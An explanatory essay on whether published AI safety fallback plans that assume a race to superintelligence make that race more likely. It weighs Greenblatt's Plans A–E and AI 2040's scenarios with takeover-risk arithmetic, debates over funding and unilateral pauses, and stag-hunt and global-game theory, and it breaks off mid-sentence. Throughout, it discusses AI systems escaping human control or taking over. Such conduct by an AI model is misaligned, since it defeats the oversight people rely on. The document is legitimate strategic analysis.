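# Can safety plans that assume racing make racing more likely?

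## What is a safety plan that assumes racing, and how could it cause racing?

A safety plan that assumes racing is a plan for limiting the dangers of advanced AI while companies or states compete to build it, with no treaty limiting them. One example is Plan D in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. It concerns an AI company whose leaders have little interest in safety. A small team inside the company worries that AI systems will escape human control, and it has a limited share of the company's computing power to work on the problem. Greenblatt proposes that the team use the AI systems it has to do as much safety research as possible, and prepare to hand the rest of the work to AI in a way that is at least plausibly safe. The plan does not slow the company or its competitors.

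The competition is over superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. It becomes a race when companies or states build AI faster than they themselves think is safe because they expect rivals to do the same. An agreement is a pause, slowdown or treaty that binds two or more rivals. A unilateral pause is when one actor stops alone. A fallback plan sets out what to do if no agreement is reached or if one breaks down. Some critics think that publishing fallback plans makes an agreement look hopeless and so helps cause the race, but others reject this.

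### Greenblatt's ladder

Plan D is one of a series of plans that Greenblatt published in October 2025. He sorted possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). For each future, he estimated its probability, how much time safety researchers would get, and the chance that AI systems would take over.

| Plan | Situation | Lead time for safety work | Probability | Takeover risk |
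|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead and spends it on safety | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company works with few resources | No set lead | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost no safety effort | None | 15% | 75% |

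Only Plan A involves an agreement between states. Plan E is hardly a plan at all, and the useful work under it is to build political will so as to move to a plan closer to Plan A.

charbel raphael, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, multiplied each probability by its risk and added up the results. The total chance of an AI takeover comes to about 38%. Plan D supplies 20 points of that and Plan E another 11, while Plan A supplies about a third of a point. This is the arithmetic behind fallback plans. If most of the danger lies in futures without an agreement, then that is where a safety researcher would look for something to fix, and Greenblatt did conclude that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D.

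The same numbers can be used to estimate how large a side effect would have to be to matter. Suppose some published work on Plan D lowers its takeover risk from 45% to 44%, which reduces the total risk by 0.45 points. If publication also moves 1.2 points of probability from Plan A to Plan D, that cancels the gain. Such a shift would be about a quarter of the chance Greenblatt gives Plan A, yet far too small for anyone to detect. If the work instead brought Plan D's risk down to 35%, the total would fall by 4.5 points, and losing all of Plan A's 5% to Plan D would add back only 1.4 points. But somebody who starts from a 30% chance of an agreement has six times as much to lose, so the calculation does little to resolve disagreement between people who start from different figures.

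The figures are one person's rough guesses, and charbel raphael disputed the one for Plan B, arguing that a slowdown by the US alone gives China time to catch up, so the lead of one to three years may not exist. Greenblatt's short reply mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies, which is a possible answer but has obvious dangers.

### The plans in AI 2040

Greenblatt and five others also wrote *AI 2040*, a long scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The nonprofit is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It calls the main storyline of *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction". In that storyline, the US and Chinese governments' actions delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

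The story forks in 2029, when the US has to choose a path. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the branches:

- Plan A is a slowdown that the US and China agree on and can each verify, and that most other countries then join.
- Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme and spend the extra lead on safety.
- Plan C is for the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety.
- Plan D is to race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety.
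- Plan S is to halt frontier development indefinitely.

The letters mostly match Greenblatt's ladder, except that Plan B here means a fight with China, whereas his was any lead secured by the US government. Plan S has no counterpart there. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S, and one wrote in the discussion of the announcement that it "might even be better than Plan A". They still prefer Plan A because they expect that a total halt would collapse into another race within a decade or so.

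All five authors who gave odds rate Plan D as the most likely path, at 25 to 50%, and give Plan A 3 to 15%. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a late July interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts Plan A "or something like it" slightly higher, at 5 to 20%. Eli Lifland, another author, estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B and 25% under Plan D.

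Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt still puts the risk of takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D, but now puts the probability of Plan D at 28%, down from 45%. Part of that drop may come from new category boundaries, since AI 2040 counts domestic regulation without sabotage as a separate path, "C+".

Greenblatt's Plan D comes with advice for the people who find themselves in it, whereas *AI 2040* presents Plan D as a warning, calling it "atrocious" and referring readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for the outcome. The AI 2040 project also considers fallbacks. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a team member explained that its alignment supplement takes the perspective of Plan C, with much less lead time. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a team member also expressed excitement about scenarios for less desirable plans that may be easier to carry out.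 Plan A itself includes a fallback in case the deal collapses. Each side's new data centres are located where the other can destroy them, so that neither side races on with the computing power it accumulated during the deal.

### Three different claims

The debate about fallback plans suffers when people confuse three claims: that a race is certain, that a race is likely, and that a particular plan should be followed if there is a race. The physicist Max Tegmark divided the AI safety community into two camps, one of which typically argues that superintelligence is inevitable, so its own company or country should build it first. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, offers a different division. Plan 1 is to seek international coordination to stop the race. Plan 2 is to make things go well "even if we're locked in a race". Someone can work on Plan 2 without believing that superintelligence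 or a race is inevitable, and can still want Plan 1 to succeed.

Negotiating to prevent a race is a waste of time if the race is certain, but it may be worthwhile if the race is only likely, because its value depends on how much negotiators can change the odds and how much that change matters. A 5% chance of avoiding a race may deserve more effort than a 50% chance if effort could raise the first to 10% but couldn't change the second. The conditional claim, about what to do if a race happens, doesn't imply any particular probability of a race, just as a hospital can buy a generator without predicting a power cut.

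The conditional claim rarely appears alone. Someone who writes at length about what to do in a race, and hardly at all about treaties, gives readers a fair idea of what they expect. Greenblatt makes the second and third claims in a single post and adds advice on where effort should go. The critics' worry arguably applies more to that advice than to any of his probabilities, because the advice can draw people away from work on an agreement even if nobody's forecast changes.

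### From a plan to a race

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the mechanism that the critics have in mind in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined it as an initially false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the belief true. His best-known example is a bank run. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, and depositors hurry to withdraw their money. The bank cannot turn its loans into cash fast enough to pay them, so it fails, which seems to confirm the rumour.

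The words "false at first" matter because if the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been accurate and the bank would have failed even without a run. Similarly, a race that follows a published plan for racing does not by itself prove that the plan caused it. To establish that, we would need to know whether the race would have happened if nobody had read the plan.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Health officials warn of an epidemic, people get vaccinated, and the epidemic never comes. Predictions of an AI race could work the same way, and Plan A more or less depends on this. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*: the US government approaches China because it has realised that it has no control over the situation while the race goes on. Fear of the race thus leads to the deal, and even a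 reader convinced that a race is the default may likewise try harder to stop it.

For a fallback plan to help cause a race in Merton's way, four things have to happen:

1. People read the plan, or hear about it.
2. They lower their estimate of how likely it is that an agreement can be reached and kept. (This estimate is the perceived feasibility of an agreement.)
3. They act on the lower estimate.
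4. Their acts make an agreement less likely.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and which links hold depends on the audience. The most important audiences are rival states, the planner's own government, AI companies, the funders and researchers who decide what safety work gets done, and the public.

Writing of this kind reaches powerful readers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. A wider audience gets much less detail. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expected that most people who encounter AI 2040 would never read it and that five points would reach them: slow down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it if the deal fails, and expect rapid change anyway. Neither this list nor Axios's report on the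 release mentions Plans B, C and D, so the public has mostly encountered AI 2040 as a call for an agreement. Greenblatt's ladder appeared on a specialist forum, where its most likely readers were the researchers and company staff it was meant for.

Whether readers then lower their estimate depends on what they believed before. Plan D tells a company employee who already thinks a treaty is hopeless nothing discouraging, but it might discourage an official who has never considered the question. There is some evidence that low odds put people off, though it concerns Plan A, the plan for an agreement, and not a fallback. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, recalled first feeling that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right and was "therefore unrealistic". On reflection he decided that the problem was hard and the plan was good, but less patient readers may stop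 at the first reaction.

A lower estimate of the odds does not necessarily change what people do. Greenblatt says that Plan A is unlikely but that pushing for something like it is worthwhile. Kokotajlo similarly told Axios that it is good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that will probably not listen. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* says that, among funders and researchers, far more money goes to making a race safer than to preventing one, and many people are reluctant even to sign a public statement in favour of stopping. The post partly attributes this to status and conformity. If that is right, some of these people would hold back whatever they thought of the odds.

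Safety plans could also lead companies to race in a way that doesn't depend on the estimate. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes its writer's hesitation to publish it, because promising but untested safety plans are "an excuse for capabilities to progress at full speed ahead". A company could use this excuse without losing faith in a treaty, either because it now sees racing as less dangerous or because it finds it useful to say so. This mechanism differs from Merton's, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

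Even when people do act on such a plan, they may not make an agreement less likely. A researcher who changes projects has almost no effect on whether Washington and Beijing can strike a deal, but a government that speeds up its own programme can have a large effect, at least if the rival responds in kind. How the rival responds depends on what it wants and what it believes about the other side. An agreement can also be lost more slowly, whatever a rival does. According to Alexander, the equipment for checking each other's data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If funders and officials give up on a deal and stop paying for that work, a president who wants one in 2029 may have no way to verify it.

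## Who thinks published fallbacks do harm, and who defends them?

In 2023, two years before Greenblatt published his ladder, Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe wrote a post called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy and Gabe had talked to safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting the development of human-level AI. Too many of them, they wrote, reasoned like this:

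1. A halt would be good, but it is infeasible.
2. So I will ask for something feasible, even if it is not ideal.
3. If I ask for a halt in public, people will take me less seriously on the feasible request.
4. So I will be careful about what I say.

Leahy and Gabe replied that the fourth step helps make the first one true, because each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for others to speak. Politicians then hear, including from companies, that only a minority of experts wants a halt. On this view, people who feel trapped by the Overton window (the range of policies that pass for respectable) are themselves keeping it in place by staying quiet.

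The critics' main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They accused safety researchers of praising these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would stop. They argued that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, could then use the policies to present a moratorium as extreme.

The argument depends on many people privately supporting a halt. One commenter asked whether most people at the companies and funders believed what Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. If they didn't, they disagreed with Leahy and Gabe, and more candour would not have produced a united call to stop. Another commenter pointed out that somebody can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone. That describes Greenblatt fairly well, since he presents his fallback alongside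 an agreement that he says is worth pushing for. The 2023 charge fits people who publish a fallback much less well than it fits people who hide their first choice.

Gabriel Alfour (2026) makes a related complaint in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*. Alfour, who started a campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI to tell lawmakers about the risk of extinction, thinks that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it, while policy organisations worry about looking respectable. If he is right, fallback plans can hardly have made these policymakers give up hope of an agreement, because they weren't hoping for one. The harm would come from experts who could have told them about the danger but chose a more respectable subject.

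### Money and social pressure

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* considers stopping a race and surviving one to be compatible aims. It argues that an extra dollar does more good when spent on stopping a race, because far more money goes to surviving one, and that this is true even for a donor who has more hope in surviving. The post gives no figures. It also doesn't count most AI policy work as an attempt to stop the race, because it says much of that work does nothing about extinction.

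The post gives a social explanation for the imbalance. Some people want the status of building superintelligence first and have persuaded themselves that they would do it most safely. Sincere safety researchers work and socialise with these people, and gradually become reluctant to publicly support a halt. Commenters on the post gave less cynical reasons for the same reluctance. A long pause might become unstable or create a stifling bureaucracy, and governments may not consider one until they have seen frightening demonstrations of what AI can do. I expect both kinds of reason matter, often to the same person.

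Another commenter added that if many respected researchers work only on surviving a race, the public will infer that they find the danger tolerable. Companies can then ask why these experts aren't demanding a stop if the risk is so high. On this account, people come to see less need for a treaty, even if they haven't lost faith in one. But a researcher who works on Plan D and also signs a public call for an agreement sends a different signal.

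The funding argument dates from October 2025 and may be out of date. In late November, Herd and cousin_it (2026) wrote in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that substantial money and effort now go to both. They give no totals there either. A month earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) had complained of the opposite imbalance in *Against SURA*, reporting that some newcomers to AI safety think the fallback is a plot to distract them from an agreement, and that older members scorn it. Both complaints could be accurate if opinion has changed faster than budgets.

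### Is coordination as hard as people assume?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts the usual premise of fallback plans, that coordinating a pause is too hard. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, observes that people tend to invoke game theory and geopolitics without naming the obstacle. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all call AI a huge danger, yet all four seem unable to leave the race. Grace asks what would go wrong if they met and agreed to pause, and whether they really couldn't persuade the other people they need or find a way to check on each other. She also asks whether China's leader won't talk or whether nobody has offered him anything he wants.

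One answer to Grace's questions is that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis depend on investors or a parent company, which could replace an executive who stopped. Another is that each of the four may think he is likely to win, or that he is the safest person to win. But negotiators could try to remove these specific obstacles, and Grace complains that the word "infeasible" discourages people from listing them.

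Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, describes a report by a working group under the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. The group assumed that leaders would prefer to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that cheats would be caught in reasonable time. It concluded that such leaders could keep up a pause for at least a decade. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train more powerful models, and would gradually replace existing chips with ones that can only run approved models. This suggests that a pause is technically feasible, but it doesn't address the critics' worry that fallback plans might make leaders less willing to pause, because the group assumed they were willing.

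Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less optimistic in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He thinks political will could change dramatically, and that the narrow supply chain for AI chips gives governments real leverage. But research on algorithms is much harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes an agreement can do more, which could limit how long the agreement lasts. An agreement would be even harder to negotiate if it allowed safety research during the pause and approval of new models afterwards.

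He nevertheless wants governments to build the ability to slow AI development, in case the evidence shows that they should. He says that in any scenario where humanity needs restraint to survive, the plan of people who rule it out "is to die". His reasoning is close to the usual case for a fallback, since someone can prepare for a treaty without believing that the talks will succeed.

### The case for preparing

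Greenblatt favours working on the likelier scenarios because most of the risk is there. Someone deciding where to put effort can compare making an agreement more likely with making its absence less deadly. On his figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A removes 0.38 points of total risk, and cutting Plan D's own risk by one point removes 0.45. These are nearly the same, so the choice depends mostly on which is easier to achieve, and that varies with who is doing the work. A technical researcher can test ways of catching a misaligned AI without any president's consent but has very little influence over a summit, while the reverse is true of a diplomat.

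Alexander goes further and argues that campaigning for a halt can damage the fallback. He sorts the paths in *AI 2040* into Plan A, which is any attempt at a global pause, hopefully one that lasts for decades, and Plan C, which covers most of the rest and is therefore broader than Greenblatt's Plan C. Alexander's Plan C applies if attempts at a global pause have failed and the race goes on. The leading companies that take misalignment seriously then agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead over the first company that doesn't take it seriously. During the pause, they use AI systems on the brink of superintelligence to help with alignment research. Just before the others catch up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is safe. Alexander calls this dangerous, but he can't think of much that would be better in such a world.

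His target is a position he names SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he defines it, safety-minded companies must stop whether or not others do, their safety-minded employees should quit, and a safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China carries on. The position includes no plan for what happens if the race continues. His argument against it goes roughly as follows:

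1. A global pause is the best outcome and worth working for, but it will probably not happen.
2. Much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in carrying out the fallback well.
3. The fallback needs safety-minded companies in the lead, with good alignment teams.
4. If those companies stop and those teams leave while others race, the fallback is gone.
5. In return, the chance of a global pause rises very little, or not at all.

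The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, an empirical claim about how governments and rivals react when a company stops or its staff resign in protest. Alexander does not oppose agreements. In an earlier comic dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he made fun of people who keep answering a proposal for a mutual pause as if it were unilateral.

### Does Alexander's Plan C amount to racing?

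Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks publishing a fallback does harm. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares the plan with a jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur and finds the same reasoning in both: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we should build it first. Anyone can believe they are the good side. Buterin asks whether the world would be better if everyone followed the same rule, a test he takes partly from Alexander's older essays. If every company and country that trusts itself speeds up now to have time for safety later, they are in a race, whatever their motives.

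Buterin's account of the plan differs from Alexander's, however. Buterin first describes it as good companies accelerating as fast as they can and working on safety afterwards. His fuller summary includes the pause among companies, but puts a period of racing before it. Alexander's definition starts with the pause among companies, after a global pause has failed. But Alexander also says the plan works better the further ahead the safety-minded companies are, which an ambitious executive could easily take as a reason to speed up. So Buterin is somewhat unfair to the text, but his worry about how companies would use it is reasonable.

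Alexander answered that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but he rejected pressing the better side to surrender in response. He compared the situation to Ukraine's, saying that war is evil but nobody should ask Ukraine to lay down its arms alone. Ben Pace quotes the reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026).

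Pace offers different comparisons. In one, any use of more than 100 nuclear weapons would end human life. A hostile country is secretly building enough of them to hold the world to ransom, and another country starts its own stockpile to get there first. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the hostile country should reward the other country or punish it too.

The two men disagree about what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger everyone, but a second doomsday arsenal endangers everyone whoever owns it. On Greenblatt's estimates, AI falls somewhere in between. He puts the risk of takeover at 20% if a leading company spends its lead on safety, against 45% in his Plan D. That is a large improvement, but few people would accept a 20% risk from anyone if they had another option.

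Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, says in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause. In the stronger version, a leading company announces that it has stopped research on new capabilities, and it defines the pause to suit its own teams. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. This version includes a fallback, which is to start training again if the pause doesn't lead others to pause.

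Irving also disputes that a conditional promise ("we will stop if you stop") must be easier to get from a company than an outright pause. A company that makes the promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. His own proposal has some of the same problem, since the company must still judge when its rivals have failed to follow.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who appeared earlier as thezvi, grants Alexander more. He agrees that a global pause may well fail and that a large share of the good outcomes would then come from the fallback, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that most of the actions in dispute help one plan at the other's expense. Educating politicians, for example, helps both, though it helps an agreement more. He also expects reasonable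 calls for companies to stop to be good even for the fallback, though he admits he is unsure whether they would help or hurt it.

If Mowshowitz is right that work on surviving a race and work on an agreement mostly support each other, that counts against the critics of fallback plans as well as against Alexander. Work on surviving a race would usually help the chances of an agreement, or at least not hurt them much. Mowshowitz adds that individuals can't infer much about what to do from a sensible balance for the world as a whole, since someone who is good at one kind of work can leave the other to other people.

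### Ruling out a pause, or trying it first

Most people in this dispute would choose an agreement if they could have one, but Amodei (2026) does not want a pause even as a first choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. The second and third are reasons not to want a pause. Only the first concerns feasibility, and only if authoritarian states would refuse to join or would cheat.

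He does want to slow down. The essay proposes legislation to set the pace of development, and he supports coordination with China on safety. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks.

Ten months earlier, Amodei had used Merton's idea himself in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The same reasoning could apply to the belief that a pause is infeasible, particularly when the person who holds it runs one of the companies that would have to pause. When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is partly making a forecast and partly reporting what he is willing to do. Still, the criticism applies less to him than to someone who wants an agreement but has given up hope of one, because he does not want to keep the possibility open.

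Earlier in November, before Amodei's essay came out, Grace (2026) had argued against the kind of view behind "undesirable". In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. She also finds it hard to believe that a world which stopped would never start again. Her view of the stakes follows if the danger is as large as she thinks. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and if so, a long delay to new medicines would be a serious harm.

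The AI Futures Project replied to Amodei the day after his essay came out. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. "If, and only if," the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless, the US should resume, as slowly as it can without losing, and try to slow China down.

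Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low requires slowing down for many years. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time, and an international agreement is probably needed. If a year or two of careful work were enough, Amodei's approach would look much better.

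The AI Futures Project publishes a fallback but makes it conditional on a real attempt at a deal. That condition is the weak point, because somebody has to decide that the talks have failed, on evidence as ambiguous as the kind Irving describes, and anyone who wants to race has a reason to declare failure early.

### How large would the harm have to be?

Greenblatt's figures allow a rough test of whether a fallback does more good than harm. Suppose that work on Plan D, which has a probability of 45%, cuts its takeover risk from 45% to 40%. This removes 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 points of total risk. Suppose also that publishing the work makes an agreement less likely and moves probability from Plan A to Plan D. Each point moved replaces a 7% risk with a 40% risk, which adds 0.33 points to the total. Publication would have to move 2.25 ÷ 0.33 = 6.8 points to cancel the benefit, but Plan A has a probability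 of only 5%. On these numbers, the work is worth publishing even if publication removes any chance of an agreement.

That conclusion is fragile. The table shows what happens with smaller benefits and other starting points.

| Starting figures | Plan D's risk | Total risk removed | Shift from A to D that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5%, D 45% | 45% to 40% | 2.25 points | 6.8 points |
| A 5%, D 45% | 45% to 44% | 0.45 points | 1.2 points |
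| A 5%, D 28% | 45% to 40% | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |
| A 30%, D 33% | 45% to 40% | 1.66 points | 5.0 points |

The third row uses Greenblatt's later probability for Plan D and leaves Plan A at 5%. The break-even shift is now smaller than Plan A's entire 5%, so publication could in principle do net harm. The last row gives Plan A a 30% chance and reduces the other plans' chances in proportion. With those probabilities, losing a sixth of the chance of an agreement is enough to cancel a five-point improvement in Plan D. The crossover comes at a starting chance of about 7%, well within the range that *AI 2040* gives.

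The risks are as uncertain as the probabilities. When charbel raphael asked the AI system Claude to redo the estimate for Plan B with Chinese competition in mind, it gave about 27%, compared with Greenblatt's 13%. That is only another guess, but the direction matters because losing an agreement does more harm when the race is worse. If Plan D's true risk were 60%, a five-point cut would still remove 2.25 points, and a shift of 4.7 points would cancel it.

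Probability can also move between other plans. A company that had meant to spend its lead on safety might read about a low-effort way to survive Plan D and decide to race. Each point that moves from Plan C to the improved Plan D adds 0.2 points of risk. But a company that would have done almost nothing might adopt the plan because it takes little effort. Each point that moves from Plan E to Plan D removes 0.35 points of risk, slightly more than a point lost from Plan A adds. Greenblatt wrote for people inside companies, so this benefit may be at least as likely as the harm to negotiations.

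The calculation also attributes all of the work's benefit to publication, but researchers could share some of the work privately with the few companies that need it. If private circulation would have brought Plan D's risk down to 41%, publication accounts for only the last percentage point of the reduction, and a shift of about 1.4 points away from Plan A would cancel that. But secrecy would also keep outsiders from finding mistakes in the plan.

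Finally, takeover is the only harm included in the sum. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments, and anyone who shares those worries will value a point of Plan A at less than 0.33. A fear of war between racing states would raise that value. The comparison also depends on how far published plans have moved the chance of an agreement, which nobody has measured.

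## When does a belief about a rival decide whether there is a race?

If a government reads a plan that assumes racing and becomes less confident that its rival will hold back, it may change its own decision or do what it was going to do anyway. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other has decided. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice, and the same table applies to its rival's choice.

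| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, and holding back while the rival races is the worst. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. The first name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off after a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing.

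If a state thinks that its rival will hold back with probability p, then on average:

- holding back is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is worthwhile only if its expected payoff, 4p, is at least 2 + p, the expected payoff from racing. This requires p, the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back, to be at least 2/3. If p falls from 0.70 to 0.60, a state that would have held back (2.8 against 2.7) now races (2.4 against 2.6). A fall of the same size from 0.90 to 0.80 changes nothing, because holding back is still better, by 3.2 to 2.8. A fall from 0.40 to 0.30 also changes nothing, because the state was already going to race.

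Defenders of fallback plans tend to think we are in that last position. Greenblatt's 5% for Plan A doesn't prove this, because it is an outsider's forecast that strong international cooperation will happen, with all the politics that involves. The p here is one government's estimate of the probability that another would hold back, which could be much higher.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. If the rival holds back, racing brings 5 instead of 4, and if the rival races, it brings 2 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. A plan that assumes racing can't make it more likely by changing expectations here, because a state will race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Reassurance can't prevent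 the race for the same reason, and an agreement would need penalties large enough that racing is no longer always the better choice.

### How doubt feeds on itself

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt to explain why states that all want peace may still arm against each other. In his account, a hunter might leave his post because he fears that another hunter doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a rabbit, or distrusts somebody else in the group. If he voices this suspicion, the others have more reason to think he will leave, so they become more likely to leave themselves, which makes leaving more sensible for him. The critics have much the same worry about fallback plans.

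States also face what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. Governments often miss this effect because they know that their own intentions are peaceful. When the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." A government that thinks this way will treat a rival's alarm as evidence of aggression, so its estimate of p falls partly because of its own actions.

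Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. Jervis thought that British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the security dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure neighbour with limited grievances. Reassurance works on a rival who is playing a stag hunt, but a rival who wants to win can exploit it.

Jervis also found a British army memorandum of 1903 about a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned that neither might build. A plan for racing that left out an agreement could mislead its readers in the same way, even if it gave no odds. Greenblatt's ladder and *AI 2040* both list an agreement first, so this criticism doesn't apply to them, although it could apply to a summary that mentions only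 Plan D.

So far, we have not explained where p comes from. If both states know the payoffs in the first table, both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way of choosing between the two, called risk dominance. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define a choice in a symmetric game like this one as risk dominant if it is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to make either choice. At p = 0.5, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so racing is risk dominant, even though mutual restraint is better for everyone.

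Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that a very small amount of doubt about the payoffs can lead to the same answer as assuming even odds. This matters because even odds look arbitrary for states that have studied each other for decades. In a global game, each player has only a private, slightly wrong estimate of the payoffs.

A simple example in Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) can be adapted to the first table. In the adapted version, holding back is worth d points more, whatever the rival does. The original table has d = 0, and a higher d means that racing is more dangerous. If d is below −1, a state races even if it is sure that its rival won't, because holding back is then worth 4 + d, which is less than the 3 it gets from racing. If d is above 2, it holds back even if it is sure that its rival will race. If d is between −1 and 2 and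 both sides know it exactly, both racing and both holding back are stable outcomes.

Now suppose each government's estimate of d has a typical error of 0.1.

1. A government whose estimate is below −1 races.
2. A government whose estimate is just above −1 would hold back if it were sure of its rival. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and a rival with an estimate below −1 races. The risk is too great, so this government races as well. The same calculation applies to every estimate up to about −0.79.
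3. Both governments can work this out. One whose estimate is just above −0.79 now has to worry about a rival just below −0.79, so it races too. The line moves up to −0.63, then to −0.49, and so on.
4. The line passes 0 in the ninth round. It stops at 0.5, where a government that gives its rival even odds no longer prefers to race.

Two governments that both estimate d at about 0 will therefore race, even though each prefers mutual restraint and can be practically certain that the other does too. They race because of a long chain of second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what somebody else believes. Each worries about a rival who worries about a rival, and so on, up to a government that would race regardless, although neither of the two is anything like that government.

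No cabinet will reason through nine rounds. Morris and Shin answer that nobody has to, because a player who simply treats the rival's two options as equally likely will make the same choice. That makes the result easier to believe, but it doesn't show that governments behave this way.

The same reasoning can also lead both sides to cooperate. Governments that estimate d above 2 hold back whatever their rival does, which reassures those with estimates just below 2 enough to hold back too, and so on down to 0.5. If both sides estimate d at 1, they both hold back, although a race would also have been stable if they had known d exactly. This is a problem for critics of fallback plans, because in the pure theory the payoffs determine what each side expects of the other, so a pessimistic plan that doesn't change the payoffs can't start a race.

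The critics can respond that the theory depends on the estimates being private. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* reports the objection that situations where coordination matters usually also produce public information, which players can use to coordinate. Morris and Shin also explain that public news can have a larger effect than its content seems to justify, because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it. A published plan is public in this sense, at least if both governments notice it.

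### Which game does AI resemble?

People who want the US to race often assume that superintelligence will give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument. They also assume that states are rational, understand what is at stake, and care above all about their own survival. They then argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

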